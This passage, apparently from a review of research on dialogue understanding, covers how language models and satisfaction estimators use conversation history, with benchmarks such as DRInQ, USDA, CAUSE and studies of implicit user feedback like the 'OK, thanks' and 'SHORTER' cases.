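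The most direct way to check whether a model uses context is to keep the words the same and change only the context, but few tests do this. *DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) does it for questions. If a father sternly asks his daughter "Have you done your homework?" while she is playing a computer game, he means that she should stop. If a panicked student asks classmates the same question, the student is admitting to not having finished. If a teaching assistant asks it after just noticing that they set the wrong assignment, they may be expressing regret.

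Arai and Ren began with 30 everyday questions, which GPT-4o expanded to 300. They listed 23 things a speaker might do with a question, such as scold, offer or apologise. For each question, they picked purposes far from its ordinary reading, and GPT-4o wrote situations in which the question would serve each purpose, along with the comment the question would imply. GPT-4o could skip combinations that made no sense, such as using the homework question to make a promise.

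In the finished test, a model reads the question and one situation and chooses among five implied comments. One is the ordinary reading, and the others come from different situations for the same question. Each wrong answer is therefore a reasonable reading in some context, so a model cannot rule it out from the question's wording alone.

Arai and Ren recruited 62 annotators to decide which answers were correct. Five annotators judged each item, and Arai and Ren kept the 819 items on which at least four agreed, then picked out 400 hard ones. The table gives each model's accuracy on these 400 items when it was not asked to explain its answer first. Guessing would give 20%.

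| Model | Accuracy on the hard items |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64% |
| GPT-5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 | 62% |
| GPT-4.1 | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58% |
| GPT-5 Mini, Qwen2.5 72B | 56% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 45% |
| Average annotator | 88% |

(The paper's introduction gives GPT-4o 76% on the hard items, which conflicts with the results table.)

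The 21-point gap between o3 and people is real but probably overstates people's advantage. At least four of five annotators agreed on every item, so if the human average comes from these same annotators, it could not have been below 80%. The hard items were also hard for models by design, because Arai and Ren favoured cases where people had rejected the reading that GPT-4o intended. That reading matched the human consensus on only 27% of the hard items, while GPT-4o scored 82% on the full set.

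Most of the models' mistakes were over-interpretations. In one item, an older sibling confidently asks a younger one, who is struggling with heavy bags, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as an offer of help, but a model chose "You clearly can't handle that by yourself". In another, a parent who had earlier ignored a child's request for louder music sheepishly asks for the music to be turned down. People took this as a request, but a model interpreted it as an apology for not considering the child's love of music.

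An assistant that made this type of mistake with "OK, thanks" might treat a satisfied user as bitter because of a single correction earlier in the chat. This risk comes from supplying the dialogue history, so a model given only the words of the utterance avoids it.

Asking models for an explanation before the answer made little difference. More specific instructions to consider the literal question, then the situation and then the speaker's intent helped small models a great deal but larger models hardly at all. With these instructions, GPT-5 Nano improved from 41% to 73% on the full set. All 12 models had come out by the end of 2025, so newer ones may well score higher.

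The context in DRInQ also differs from dialogue history. Ma and colleagues distinguish linguistic context, such as the surrounding sentences, from the time, place and social setting. DRInQ supplies the setting in a sentence that may describe the speaker as stern or panicked. A booking assistant gets no such description and has to infer impatience when the user types "Friday" for the third time. The test shows that language models can interpret the same words differently in different situations, but the description may make the task easier than it is in a chat.

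### Can text alone teach what speakers intend?

In 2020, the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system trained only on linguistic form, such as text, cannot learn meaning. They defined meaning as the relation between expressions and the communicative intents speakers use them to express. These intents concern things outside language, such as a table in a restaurant, which are not in the text a model learns from.

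They illustrated this with a clever octopus that taps an underwater cable between two people stranded on separate islands. The octopus has never seen the islands, but it learns to predict the messages so well that it can cut the cable and impersonate one of the people. It handles pleasantries well, but when the other person is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus has no useful answer because it has never connected the words to any sticks or bears.

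One reply is that the distributional approach can separate the contented and resigned uses of "OK, thanks" if a model learns from enough surrounding text. The counts that Jurafsky and Martin describe cover four words on either side of a word, but a large language model learns to predict text from long stretches of what came before. In those stretches, users who have been refused three times will tend to continue differently from users with a confirmed booking. The two uses would then have different distributions, which earlier models missed because their context window was too narrow.

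This reply refutes the claim that distribution cannot separate two uses of the same phrase. It doesn't refute Bender and Koller, because their octopus already listens to whole conversations. They object that any amount of conversation is still form. An answer would have to show either that long conversations contain enough evidence about the world to recover what speakers intend, or that intent does not require the connection to things outside language that Bender and Koller have in mind.

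Noble and Maraev's system recognised rare dialogue acts much better after further pre-training on unlabelled conversations, which suggests that such conversations contain information about what utterances do. The system still needed labelled examples to use that information. He and Xu gave GPT-4 no labelled examples, yet it identified more of the tutors' acts when it could read the earlier turns, so it must have learned something general about how replies relate to what precedes them.

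However, GPT-4 had not learned from text alone. He and Xu note that such models are also trained on human feedback, in which people judge their replies. Those judgements reflect what people wanted, which is information the octopus did not have, so the success of such a model is weak evidence about what form alone can teach. DRInQ has the same limitation, since the training of the models it covers also went beyond plain text prediction.

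*Pragmatics beyond humans* (2025) cites two 2024 papers, one by Reto Gubelmann and one by Zachary Rosen and Rick Dale, against the view that language models perform speech acts when they produce language. Even if models do not perform speech acts, they could still recognise those of others, for example by correctly labelling a user's message as a promise.

Models also seem to have learned some conversational acts less well than others. *Dialogue Acts as a Lens on Human–LLM Interaction* (2025) reports that the mix of acts in models' replies differs significantly from that in human conversation, and that backchannels are among the acts that are harder for models to predict. People seldom write backchannels such as "uh-huh", so ordinary text may contain too few examples. Training on recordings of more conversations could fix that problem, which would be separate from the gap between form and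 intent that Bender and Koller describe.

A more direct way to test the window explanation would be to train two copies of the same model on the same conversations, one with the turns in order and the other with the turns shuffled between conversations. Both would train on the same sentences, but only the first could learn how an "OK" relates to what came before it. If the first copy were better at distinguishing acceptance from resignation when both were given the full history, the difference would have to come from how the turns were arranged in the training data.

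## How satisfaction models use the course of a conversation

*User Satisfaction Estimation with Sequential Dialogue Act Modeling in Goal-oriented Conversational Systems* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compares two chats with a Chinese online retailer's customer service, taken from JDDC, a large collection of real chats. Both users end by asking for a human agent, but readers judged one satisfied and the other dissatisfied. As in the two booking chats, the difference lies in the earlier turns. The satisfied user had moved from topic to topic before asking for an agent, while the dissatisfied user had kept repeating requests.

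According to *Simulating User Satisfaction for the Evaluation of Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, when the system failed to understand what users needed, about 64% of them gave more information, 17% switched to a human agent and 10% quit. Someone who quits may therefore have already explained the request several times.

### How USDA reads a dialogue

Deng and colleagues built a model called USDA, which predicts satisfaction from what the user and system said and from the sequence of the user's dialogue acts. It first divides the dialogue into exchanges, each made up of a user message and the system's reply. (The last exchange contains only the user's final message.) BERT reads each exchange separately and turns it into a vector:

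h_t = BERT(user message t, system reply t)

Because BERT reads the request and the reply together, the vector can reflect that a user asked for Friday and got Saturday. It can't yet reflect that the user had asked for Friday before. For that, a second transformer reads the vectors of all the exchanges and updates each one in the light of the others:

c_1, ..., c_T = Transformer(h_1, ..., h_T)

The next step is to predict the user's acts. From each c_t, a small network computes a list of scores, a_t, with one score for each possible act. The model then looks for the best sequence of acts for the whole dialogue:

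score of a sequence = sum of the scores of its acts + sum of the scores of its transitions

A transition score measures how plausible one act is after another, much like the discourse grammar that Stolcke and colleagues used for telephone calls.

Two recurrent networks of a type called GRU then go through the dialogue in order. One follows the content and the other follows the act scores:

content: v_t = GRU(c_t, v_(t−1))

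acts: u_t = GRU(a_t, u_(t−1))

Some exchanges matter more than others, so the model uses attention to give each one a weight. It adds up the weighted v vectors to get a summary of the content, and the weighted u vectors to get a summary of the acts. Finally, it mixes the two summaries:

dialogue vector = g × act summary + (1 − g) × content summary

The model computes g, a number between 0 and 1, from both summaries, so the balance can differ between dialogues. A final layer turns the dialogue vector into probabilities for "satisfied", "neutral" and "dissatisfied".

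USDA learns to predict dialogue acts and satisfaction together, but errors on acts count for only a hundredth as much as errors on satisfaction. When the acts are unlabelled, another version of the model sorts the exchanges into 20 clusters and uses those instead. In conversations about films, the researchers could recognise some clusters as accepting a suggestion, rejecting one, or having already seen the film.

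Before this training, the researchers pretrain the transformers on two tasks that need no human labels. In the first, the model identifies system replies swapped in from other dialogues. In the second, it detects dialogues with missing or shuffled exchanges. The model was better at detecting unsuitable replies, with an F1 of about 85–90%, than disrupted sequences, with an F1 of 60–70%.

### What USDA gains over BERT

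The main baseline is BERT, given the last 512 tokens of the dialogue as one text. The table gives F1 scores, averaged over the three satisfaction classes, for four collections. MultiWOZ and SGD contain conversations about tasks such as booking restaurants and taxis, and ReDial contains film recommendations. Guessing would score about 33.

| Model | MultiWOZ | SGD | JDDC | ReDial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
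| BERT | 45.9 | 53.7 | 59.5 | 50.0 |
| USDA without acts | 48.9 | 57.0 | 61.7 | 53.4 |
| USDA with labelled acts | 50.6 | 60.1 | 62.6 | – |

About half or more of the improvement comes from reading the dialogue exchange by exchange, without using dialogue acts. ReDial had no act labels to train on, but the version with clusters scored 55.5. On JDDC, the version with clusters scored 64.0, higher than the version with labelled acts. JDDC has 236 act labels, and USDA predicted them poorly, which probably made them less useful as evidence.

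Removing parts of the model measures more directly what each contributes. On SGD's validation data, the full model scored 60.2, and removing the act features lowered this to 57.1. Replacing the recurrent networks with a plain average over the exchanges gave 58.7. Skipping both practice exercises gave 57.3, almost as large a drop as removing the act features.

The largest gains were on dissatisfied users. With labelled acts, F1 for these users on SGD rose from BERT's 60.1 to 71.8, while F1 for satisfied users rose from 53.4 to 58.3. A company that wants to find failed chats would care most about the F1 for dissatisfied users.

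Deng and colleagues also report that the final mixture generally gave more weight to content than to acts, except on ReDial. To see which acts the model relied on, they listed the sequences most strongly associated with each prediction. On SGD, the model associated dissatisfaction with users making a request, choosing something and then asking twice for alternatives. On JDDC, it associated dissatisfaction with users asking for a human agent, doing something else and then asking for an agent again.

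Thanking pointed to satisfaction on both MultiWOZ and SGD. This is usually sensible, but the "thanks" in the failed booking chat would count towards satisfaction, and the three attempts to get a table would have to outweigh it. The lists are based on the model's own predictions, so they show what it has learned to associate with satisfaction, including any mistakes.

None of these comparisons measures how much the conversation history itself helps, because BERT also receives it as input. The dialogues average about nine exchanges, so many of them probably fit completely within BERT's 512-token limit. USDA's advantage therefore comes from how it organises the conversation.

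An experiment in the paper's appendix tests the use of history more directly by varying how many turns each model reads. BERT's performance stayed fairly flat, while USDA improved up to a certain number of turns. A third model, which like USDA predicts acts and satisfaction together, got worse with more turns. As Milajevs and Purver found with dialogue acts, extra history can hurt a model that doesn't handle it well.

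### What the current exchange can predict by itself

The most useful experiment for the two booking chats would be to train the same model twice, once on the wording of the last message and once on the full dialogue. There seems to be no such published comparison for task-oriented systems. The neural networks in *Simulating User Satisfaction for the Evaluation of Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* all take the dialogue so far as input.

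That paper supplied the satisfaction labels for Deng and colleagues, and these labels would make it hard to interpret a test of a model that reads only the user's last message. The annotators had to rate the user's satisfaction just before each user message, based on the conversation up to that point. If a user wrote "OK, thanks", the rating for that turn was supposed to ignore those words. The model would do badly partly because it would be reading only the message that the annotators were supposed to ignore.

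Research on Interaction Quality includes a direct test of conversation history, but not of wording. Interaction Quality is a rating from 1 to 5 that experts give to a recorded call by imagining themselves in the caller's place. In *Analysis of Temporal Features for Interaction Quality Estimation*, Ultes, Schmitt and Minker (2016) used 200 calls to Pittsburgh's automated bus line. Three experts rated each of the 4,885 exchanges, starting every call at 5 and considering everything that had happened so far.

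Ultes and colleagues took the model's input from the system's logs and left out the text of the messages. The input included whether speech recognition had succeeded and the recogniser's confidence score. They described each moment of a call at three levels: the current exchange, the last three exchanges, and the whole call so far. At the second and third levels, the parameters were counts and averages, such as how often recognition had succeeded.

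The table gives recall averaged over the five ratings. Recall is the share of cases with a given rating that the model identified. Guessing would give 0.20.

| Parameters given to the model | Average recall |
|---|---|
| Current exchange | 0.328 |
| Last three exchanges | 0.338 |
| Whole call so far | 0.443 |
| All three levels | 0.475 |

History made a large difference. The separate parameters for the current exchange, on the other hand, were almost redundant, since removing them lowered the score only from 0.475 to 0.466, which was not statistically significant. (The counts for the longer periods also include the current exchange, so the model still had some information about it.)

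Using a slightly larger set of parameters, Ultes and colleagues raised recall from 0.495 to 0.549 by extending the recent period from three exchanges to nine. Longer periods gave no further improvement. They point out that a successful call to the bus line takes at least nine exchanges, so the best length may depend on the task. Judging how a call is going takes more context than labelling dialogue acts, such as answers, on Switchboard, where two earlier utterances were enough.

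These results may exaggerate the value of history. The experts were told to consider the whole call so far, so history was part of what they were rating. A caller's own feelings might depend more on the last few seconds.

The second reason is that earlier studies had allowed exchanges from the same call into both the training and the test data, as Ultes (2020) explains in *Improving Interaction Quality Estimation with BiLSTMs*. The history at the twelfth exchange is almost the same as at the eleventh, and the rating usually is too. A model trained on the eleventh can therefore do well on the twelfth by recognising the call. When Ultes put each call entirely in one set or the other, a neural network's recall fell from 0.75 to 0.54, and the recall of an older model with hand-designed history parameters fell from 0.55 to 0.44.

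The 2016 comparison probably has the same flaw, which would help the history parameters most because they change slowly during a call. The true gain from history is therefore probably smaller than the rise from 0.328 to 0.475, but it is unlikely to be zero. The network that scored 0.54 on the stricter test received only simple parameters for each exchange, such as whether the system had repeated its question, and learned how to combine them over the call. People scored 0.69 on the same task.

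### When the users rate the conversation themselves

In *Multi-domain Conversation Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation*, Amazon researchers Bodigutla, Polymenakos and Matsoukas (2019) tested models against 1,042 ratings that ten users gave at the end of their own conversations with Alexa. They trained one model to rate individual turns, then gave the average of its predicted ratings to a second model that judged the whole dialogue. With this average, the second model told satisfied users from dissatisfied ones with 79% accuracy, up from 68%.

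A simpler type of model had already reached 73% without the turn ratings, so the improvement is smaller than it looks. With only about 100 dialogues in the test set, even a gain of six points is uncertain. The models without turn ratings also had statistics about the whole dialogue, such as how often the user interrupted. The comparison therefore suggests that the quality of each turn is a useful summary of a conversation, but again it doesn't isolate the effect of history.

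Bodigutla, Tiwari and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Turn and Dialogue level User Satisfaction Estimation on Multi-Domain Conversations*, replaced most of the hand-designed statistics with a recurrent network that processes the turns in order. On a larger set of dialogues, a network given only numerical features, such as the speech recogniser's confidence, produced scores that correlated at 0.48 with users' ratings. Adding vectors for the text of the requests and replies raised the correlation to 0.66, so the text contained a lot of information that the numerical features lacked. The best model, which was also trained to rate each turn, reached 0.70.

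One of its errors is very close to the failed booking chat. A user asks for a table at a restaurant and learns that the system doesn't support this. The user then asks for a table for three somewhere else, gives a time and a date, and is told that no restaurant matches. The user says "Ok" and then "Stop". The model predicted a rating of 2.3, but the user gave 4 out of 5. (The paper notes that this was not a real user's conversation with the live system.)

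Most people reading that dialogue would probably have made the same mistake. The history shows that the request failed, but not how much the user minded. Bodigutla and colleagues call the user generous and suggest accounting for individual preferences, which would require information from outside the conversation.

### Rewriting the system's last reply

A model can score well on satisfaction data without making much use of the dialogue. In the version of MultiWOZ that *CAUSE* uses, about 95% of the test cases are labelled satisfied, so a model that always predicts "satisfied" will be right about that often. *CAUSE* tests for this by changing the system's last reply so that the correct label flips.

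GPT-4 wrote the new replies. If the system had met the user's request, GPT-4 had to write a reply that failed to meet it, and vice versa. Two people judged each altered dialogue, a third settled disagreements, and the researchers kept only the dialogues whose label had changed. GPT-4 succeeded in 64% of cases on MultiWOZ and 80% on SGD. It was better at writing replies that failed to meet a request than replies that met one, so almost all of the altered dialogues are dissatisfying.

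The table shows accuracy on the original and altered dialogues. BERT and ASAP, a model designed to follow changes in satisfaction from turn to turn, were trained on thousands of labelled examples. Zephyr and Mistral, two small open language models, received only instructions and a few examples.

| Model | MultiWOZ, original | MultiWOZ, altered | SGD, original | SGD, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
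| BERT | 95.3% | 3.5% | 91.3% | 2.8% |
| ASAP | 95.0% | 4.2% | 92.1% | 5.0% |
| Zephyr | 73.8% | 89.0% | 84.6% | 83.7% |
| Mistral | 80.1% | 82.3% | 87.0% | 73.7% |

BERT's scores on MultiWOZ are exactly what a model would get by predicting "satisfied" every time. It had apparently learned that this label was common, but nothing strong enough to make it predict "dissatisfied" instead. Showing BERT the dissatisfied training examples 20 times as often raised its accuracy on the altered MultiWOZ dialogues to only 12.3%.

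The altered dialogues have the opposite imbalance, so a model that always answered "dissatisfied" would do very well on them. The fairest comparison combines the original and altered dialogues. On the combined MultiWOZ set, Mistral was right 81.0% of the time and Zephyr 79.7%. BERT and ASAP were right just under 60% of the time, about the same as a model that always answered "satisfied". Mistral and Zephyr must therefore have responded to the change in the reply.

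BERT did not fail this badly for Deng and colleagues, although the ratings came from the same source. They counted any average rating below 3 as dissatisfied, which put 27% of their MultiWOZ cases in that class. In *CAUSE*, the figure for the whole collection is about 6%. The shares probably differ because a single rating of 2 alongside two 3s pulls the average below 3 but would not change a majority label. A model trained on more dissatisfied examples is less likely to give the same answer every time.

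The test shows whether a model notices a failure in the most recent reply. Sometimes the model needs the earlier turns to do this, since "I've booked you a table for Saturday" is a failure only if the user wanted another day. But a reply such as "Sorry, I can't help with that" is recognisable as a failure by itself. To test whether a model can distinguish the two booking chats, researchers would instead have to change the earlier turns and keep the ending the same.

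### Scoring rubrics written by a language model

Zephyr and Mistral used a short definition of satisfaction. SPUR (Supervised Prompting for User satisfaction Rubrics), a method that Lin and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses a language model to derive more detailed criteria from conversations that people have already labelled. The model writes one list of criteria typical of satisfied users and another typical of dissatisfied users, then scores new conversations against both. *Speaking the Right Language* (2025) subtracts the dissatisfaction score from the satisfaction score, giving a result between −100 and 100.

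*Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) includes an example prompt for the scoring step. The language model is given both lists and the conversation, and must give the numbers of the criteria that apply. It must then choose "satisfied" or "dissatisfied", state its confidence and give a one-sentence reason. Someone checking the result can see which criteria the model applied, which is much harder to tell from USDA's vectors.

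Criteria of this type can describe the course of a conversation, for example that a user had to repeat a request. They can also describe single phrases, and the two kinds of criteria may conflict. A rubric in *BoRP* (2026), generated with help from a language model, has five levels. The highest is for explicit approval, and its examples include "Thank you very much". The next is for users who continue with related questions or who express clear approval after a poor start. The second lowest is for conversations with explicit obstacles.

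The failed booking chat fits more than one of these levels. Its obstacles suggest a low score, but a scorer that took "thanks" as approval might decide the chat had recovered from a poor start. The rubric requires "clear approval", so a careful scorer could reject that reading. Although the rubric was meant to solve this problem, the scorer still has to decide whether "thanks" expresses approval.

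SPUR has not done especially well on the older task-oriented collections. In *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (2025), its results on MultiWOZ, SGD and ReDial ranged from 32.1 to 67.1, depending on the collection and measure. The test may have put SPUR at a disadvantage because it included a neutral class, and SPUR distinguishes only satisfied and dissatisfied users. The researchers had to treat a range of scores around zero as neutral. Lin and colleagues designed SPUR for conversations with language-model assistants, where users' reactions may be easier to describe in general terms.

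### Following changes in emotion

*A Benchmark for Joint Dialogue Satisfaction, Emotion Recognition, and Emotion State Transition* (March 2026) describes the course of a conversation in another way, by labelling each user message for emotion, change of emotion and satisfaction. Bian, Su and colleagues built this Chinese benchmark by imitating transcribed calls to create 90,000 telephone-company service dialogues, which contain about 1.6 million user messages.

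The researchers use seven emotion labels: gratitude, worry, anger, insult, disappointment, anxiety and no emotion. To label changes, they group these into positive, negative and neutral, then compare the current message with the first meaningful one in the dialogue. A customer who starts angry and ends grateful goes from negative to positive. The label doesn't record what happens in between. If a customer starts calmly, gets angry and finally says thank you, the last message is labeled as a change from neutral to positive, just as it would be in a call without any trouble.

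Bian and colleagues trained eight language models, along with USDA and ASAP, on part of the data. LLaMA 2, with 7 billion parameters, did best on satisfaction, with an F1 of 0.82. USDA scored 0.69, about the same as several language models, and LLaMA 3 scored only 0.51. Changes of emotion were harder, and no model scored above 0.59. The researchers did not compare the models' performance with and without the earlier turns.

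High scores on satisfaction are hard to interpret here because the satisfaction labels come from the emotion labels. A script marked every grateful message as satisfied, every message without emotion as neutral, and all the others as dissatisfied. Two graduate students then checked the results, but the published totals for each satisfaction class still match the emotion totals exactly. A customer worried about a bill therefore counts as dissatisfied even if the service is excellent.

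The same rule can mislabel polite users whose request has failed. If an annotator labels "OK, thanks" as gratitude, the script marks the user as satisfied, whatever happened earlier in the call. A model that recognised from the history that the user had given up would then be marked wrong.

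## Detecting dissatisfaction in conversations with language-model assistants

USDA and the models tested in *CAUSE* mostly rate conversations with a definite task, such as booking a restaurant. People ask ChatGPT and similar assistants for almost anything, and there is rarely a record, such as a booking, that shows whether they got it. Companies and researchers therefore look for evidence in what the user does next, especially the next message. They call this evidence implicit feedback, as opposed to a rating the user gives on purpose.

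### Complaints, interruptions and swear words

Chatbot developers used implicit feedback before large language models became common. In *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (2019), Hancock, Bordes and colleagues built a chatbot that estimated how satisfied the user was. If the estimate was low, the chatbot asked what it should have said and learned from the answer. They point out that a user's satisfaction is hard to predict from the chatbot's message, but much easier to judge once the user has replied with something like "What are you talking about?"

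Their first detector searched for a list of common complaint expressions. Of the cases it flagged, 91% really were dissatisfied (its precision), but it found only 27% of all dissatisfied cases (its recall). A neural network trained on 1,000 rated examples scored 84% on both measures. The network also read the chatbot's preceding message, but it could learn many more expressions than the list contained, so the improvement doesn't show how much that message helped.

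Developers of Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, also used behaviour to detect dissatisfaction. *A Scalable Framework for Learning From Implicit User Feedback* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2020) lists interruptions, abandoned conversations and phrases such as "I said" among the signs. If a request failed and the user's rephrased version worked, the method used the second request to correct the system's interpretation of the first. For *Large-scale Hybrid Approach for Predicting User Satisfaction with Conversational Agents*, Park, Yuan and colleagues (2020) instead had Alexa ask some users "Did I answer your question?" The answers leaned positive, partly because Alexa could not ask people who had interrupted it or told it to stop.

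At least one product still uses a word list. In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally leaked the source code of its coding assistant, Claude Code. According to Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear*, the code searches users' messages for profanity, insults and phrases such as "this sucks", and appears to record a match as negative. Alex Kim, a developer who analysed the leak, told the magazine that the search costs almost nothing to run, whereas a language model would be expensive at that scale, and that a match does not change the assistant's replies. Tangermann, in *Claude Leak Shows That Anthropic Is Tracking Users’ Vulgar Language*, quotes Claude Code's creator, Boris Cherny, confirming that the company uses the count as one sign of whether people are having a good experience.

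A list like this can't detect a user who gives up with "OK, thanks", and judging by Hancock and colleagues' results, it probably misses most other dissatisfied users too. That matters less when comparing one release with the next, because if a steady 5% of frustrated users swear, a doubled count still suggests that frustration has doubled. But the list would be a poor way to decide which individual conversations had failed. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology warned in the magazine that companies can reuse a signal collected for one purpose in other parts of a product.

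A detector can also combine wording with the course of the conversation. *TRACE* (2026) describes one that looks for failed database queries, abandoned sessions, negative language and users who repeat or correct themselves. It multiplies its confidence in each sign by a weight and keeps the highest result:

score = highest value of (weight of a sign × confidence in it)

Explicit signs, such as a thumbs-down, have a weight of 1.0, and implicit signs have a weight of 0.8 or 0.5. The system sends a session for further analysis if it contains an explicit sign or scores at least 0.7. In the failed booking chat, the user repeats the number of people and the day. If repetition had a weight of 0.8 and the detector were 90% confident of it, the score would be 0.72, and the polite last message would not lower it. But signs with a weight of 0.5 could never reach the threshold, however many there were,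 because the formula does not add them up.

### What sentiment finds in developers' messages

In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) replaced the word list with a language model. They studied nine weeks of conversations between 372 Google developers and the company's internal coding assistant. They used Gemini 1.5 Flash to rate the sentiment of each user message after the first on a five-point scale, and treated the rating as feedback on the assistant's preceding reply.

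About 7% of all user messages were negative and 1% were positive, so the method found a signal in about 8%. Users had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down in only 0.6% of cases. The method found roughly 13 times as many signals without asking users to do anything extra.

To check the model's ratings, two of the researchers read 50 messages from each class (positive, neutral and negative) in context, including the assistant's replies and what the user wrote next. The model's ratings matched the human judgements for 75% of messages overall, 85% of negative messages and 69% of positive ones. The words alone are therefore a useful guide, but they are least reliable for positive messages, which would probably include "OK, thanks".

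Neutral messages made up a third of the sample but about 90% of the messages that the model rated, so the 75% does not estimate accuracy across all the conversations. If people found signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in only a tenth of the neutral messages, that would be about 2,700 messages, almost as many as the method found in total. The 8% is therefore weak evidence of how many users were pleased or annoyed.

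Developers often paste error messages into a chat, and the model misclassified many of these as negative sentiment. Nam and colleagues added a step in which a language model separates the user's own words from the pasted text and rates only the user's words. This avoids the misclassification, but it can also remove useful evidence. If the assistant has just said that it fixed an error and the user pastes the same error again, the fix has failed, even if the user adds nothing. Recognising this requires both the pasted text and the assistant's last reply.

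Negative conversations were also longer, averaging about ten turns, compared with six for positive conversations and four for neutral ones. Developers whose messages were more negative in the first four weeks of one comparison were slightly less likely to use the assistant in the next four. The correlation was only 0.15, and many other things affect whether someone keeps using a tool.

### Can a model find the messages that follow a disliked response?

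Nam and colleagues compared their ratings mainly with the judgement of outside readers. Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fluent Responses*, used self-reported labels from a collection of real ChatGPT conversations in which users had marked the responses that dissatisfied them. After preparation, the English part contained 107 dialogues and 824 user messages, of which 147 (17.8%) came directly after a marked response.

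The models had to identify these 147 messages. Some might contain a complaint, but others might look like ordinary requests, because the label depends on how the user felt about the response, whether or not the message expressed that feeling.

Saito and colleagues gave each model four inputs: the assistant's last response alone, the user's message alone, the response and the message together, and the message together with the user's previous message. A model given only the user's message is a words-only model. The last two inputs each add one piece of dialogue history to that message.

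They measured performance by the area under the precision–recall curve. A model ranks the messages from most to least likely to be dissatisfied. Checking only the top of the list usually gives high precision but low recall, and going further down raises recall but adds false alarms. The area summarises precision over all levels of recall. For example, if a model ranks five messages and the two dissatisfied ones come first and fourth, precision is 1/1 at the first and 2/4 at the second, so the average is 75%. A random ranking of the ChatGPT messages would score about 17.8%, the share that are dissatisfied, because its precision would be about the same at every point in the list.

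The table gives the average score over five random divisions of the data.

| Model | Response only | Message only | Response and message | Previous and current message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small, fine-tuned | 32.0 | 33.1 | 33.0 | 33.2 |
| GPT-5.1, no examples | 20.3 | 25.9 | 19.9 | 23.7 |
| GPT-5.1, two examples | 18.9 | 26.1 | 20.7 | 26.0 |
| Outlier detector, BERT embeddings | 24.3 | 21.2 | 25.5 | 22.0 |
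| Outlier detector, OpenAI embeddings | 26.2 | 20.0 | 27.5 | 32.8 |

All the message-only scores are above chance, so users' words reveal something about their dissatisfaction. But none of the scores is high. Even at 33%, a company using the model to find unhappy users would have to sort through many false alarms.

GPT-5.1 was worse at detecting dissatisfaction when its input included the assistant's response. When it was given no examples, its score fell from 25.9 to 19.9, barely better than chance. In one case from Saito and colleagues, ChatGPT explains how to write a search function and the user replies with a line of code, "displaySearchResults(results)". GPT-5.1 wrongly labelled this reply as dissatisfied, but only when the response was included. They suggest that it mistook a change of subject for a sign of dissatisfaction. *TRACE* treats an abrupt change of subject as a possible sign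 of giving up, so its detector could make the same mistake.

The instructions probably contributed to these errors. GPT-5.1 had to label a message as dissatisfied if the user "might be feeling dissatisfied", and a conversation gives many more reasons to suspect dissatisfaction than a single message does. Most of the models' mistakes in the DRInQ test also came from reading too much into a situation. The gap between GPT-5.1 and BERT-small is not a fair comparison of how well they understand users, because the measure depends on ranking, which favours BERT-small's probabilities over GPT-5.1's yes-or-no answers.

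The outlier detector instead converts the input into an embedding and checks how isolated that embedding is compared with its neighbours. It does not learn from the satisfaction labels, so it can find dissatisfied messages only if they are unusual. With OpenAI's embeddings, the detector scored 20.0 on the message alone, close to chance. Adding the user's previous message raised this to 32.8, the largest improvement in the English results. With the same embeddings, three other outlier methods improved by 4 to 10 points, so the benefit does not depend on one method. With BERT embeddings, the gains were only about 1 to 3 points.

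However, BERT-small scored 33.1 from the message alone and gained almost nothing from adding the previous message. In this study, history raised a weak method to the level of the best words-only model but did not clearly raise any model above it.

BERT-small's result is also hard to interpret, because it scored almost as well (32.0) when it read only the assistant's response and not what the user wrote afterwards. Perhaps some types of response often disappoint people. But the researchers split the data by message, so messages from one dialogue could occur in both the training and test data, and a model might have learned that conversations about a certain Instagram page tended to go badly. Ultes found that scores for the Pittsburgh bus line fell sharply when each call could occur in only one of the two sets. Saito and colleagues limited the problem by supplying at most one earlier message,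 and they recommend splitting by dialogue when more data is available.

### What "SHORTER" reveals

One user asked ChatGPT for an Instagram biography for an Apple Watch shop. ChatGPT wrote one, and the user replied "SHORTER". The user had marked the biography as dissatisfying. The outlier detector found this reply more easily when it also had the user's previous message.

A user's one-word message "SHORTER" doesn't show by itself what should be shorter, or whether the user is annoyed or just refining a request. The user's previous message was a full request, so the user has gone from writing in full to writing one word. That request was also in capitals, so although capitals often suggest shouting, here they don't indicate that the user's mood has changed. A model that sees only the word "SHORTER" can't distinguish someone who always types in capitals from someone who has just started.

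To find what such cases have in common, Saito and colleagues compared 30 dissatisfied messages that were easier to detect when the detector also had the previous message with 24 that it ranked highly under three of the inputs. Messages in the first group averaged 10 words, and those in the second averaged 28. The first group also differed more in style from the user's previous message, with an average similarity of 0.74 compared with 0.93 for the second group, where 1 means the same style.

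The researchers interpret this as two separate benefits of history, which supplies information that short messages lack and reveals changes in style. The two may be hard to separate because the researchers calculated a message's style by averaging over its words, and an average over a few words varies more than an average over many. Short messages would therefore tend to look like a change of style even if the user was writing the same way as before.

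Users can also show dissatisfaction by repeating a request almost unchanged. Another user asked for "10 more" unusual uses for a brick, then for "5 more". The user had marked the ten uses as dissatisfying. The outlier detector gave the second message a low score because it was so similar to the first, but a model trained on labelled examples identified it correctly. Someone who hadn't seen the label might well think the user asked for "5 more" because they liked the list. Saito and colleagues note that their data contains very similar messages with opposite labels.

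Adding the user's previous message did not clearly help in other languages. For 152 Polish messages, the outlier detector with OpenAI embeddings scored 15.9 from the message alone and 16.7 with the user's previous message, but 37.5 with the assistant's response. In Spanish and Japanese, the detector also scored higher with the response than with the previous message. These samples are tiny, with only six dialogues in Spanish, and the researchers had to run the detector differently because they had too little training data. The results are therefore weak evidence of cultural differences, but they are a reason not to assume that the English result holds in other languages.

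### Longer histories and users who say nothing

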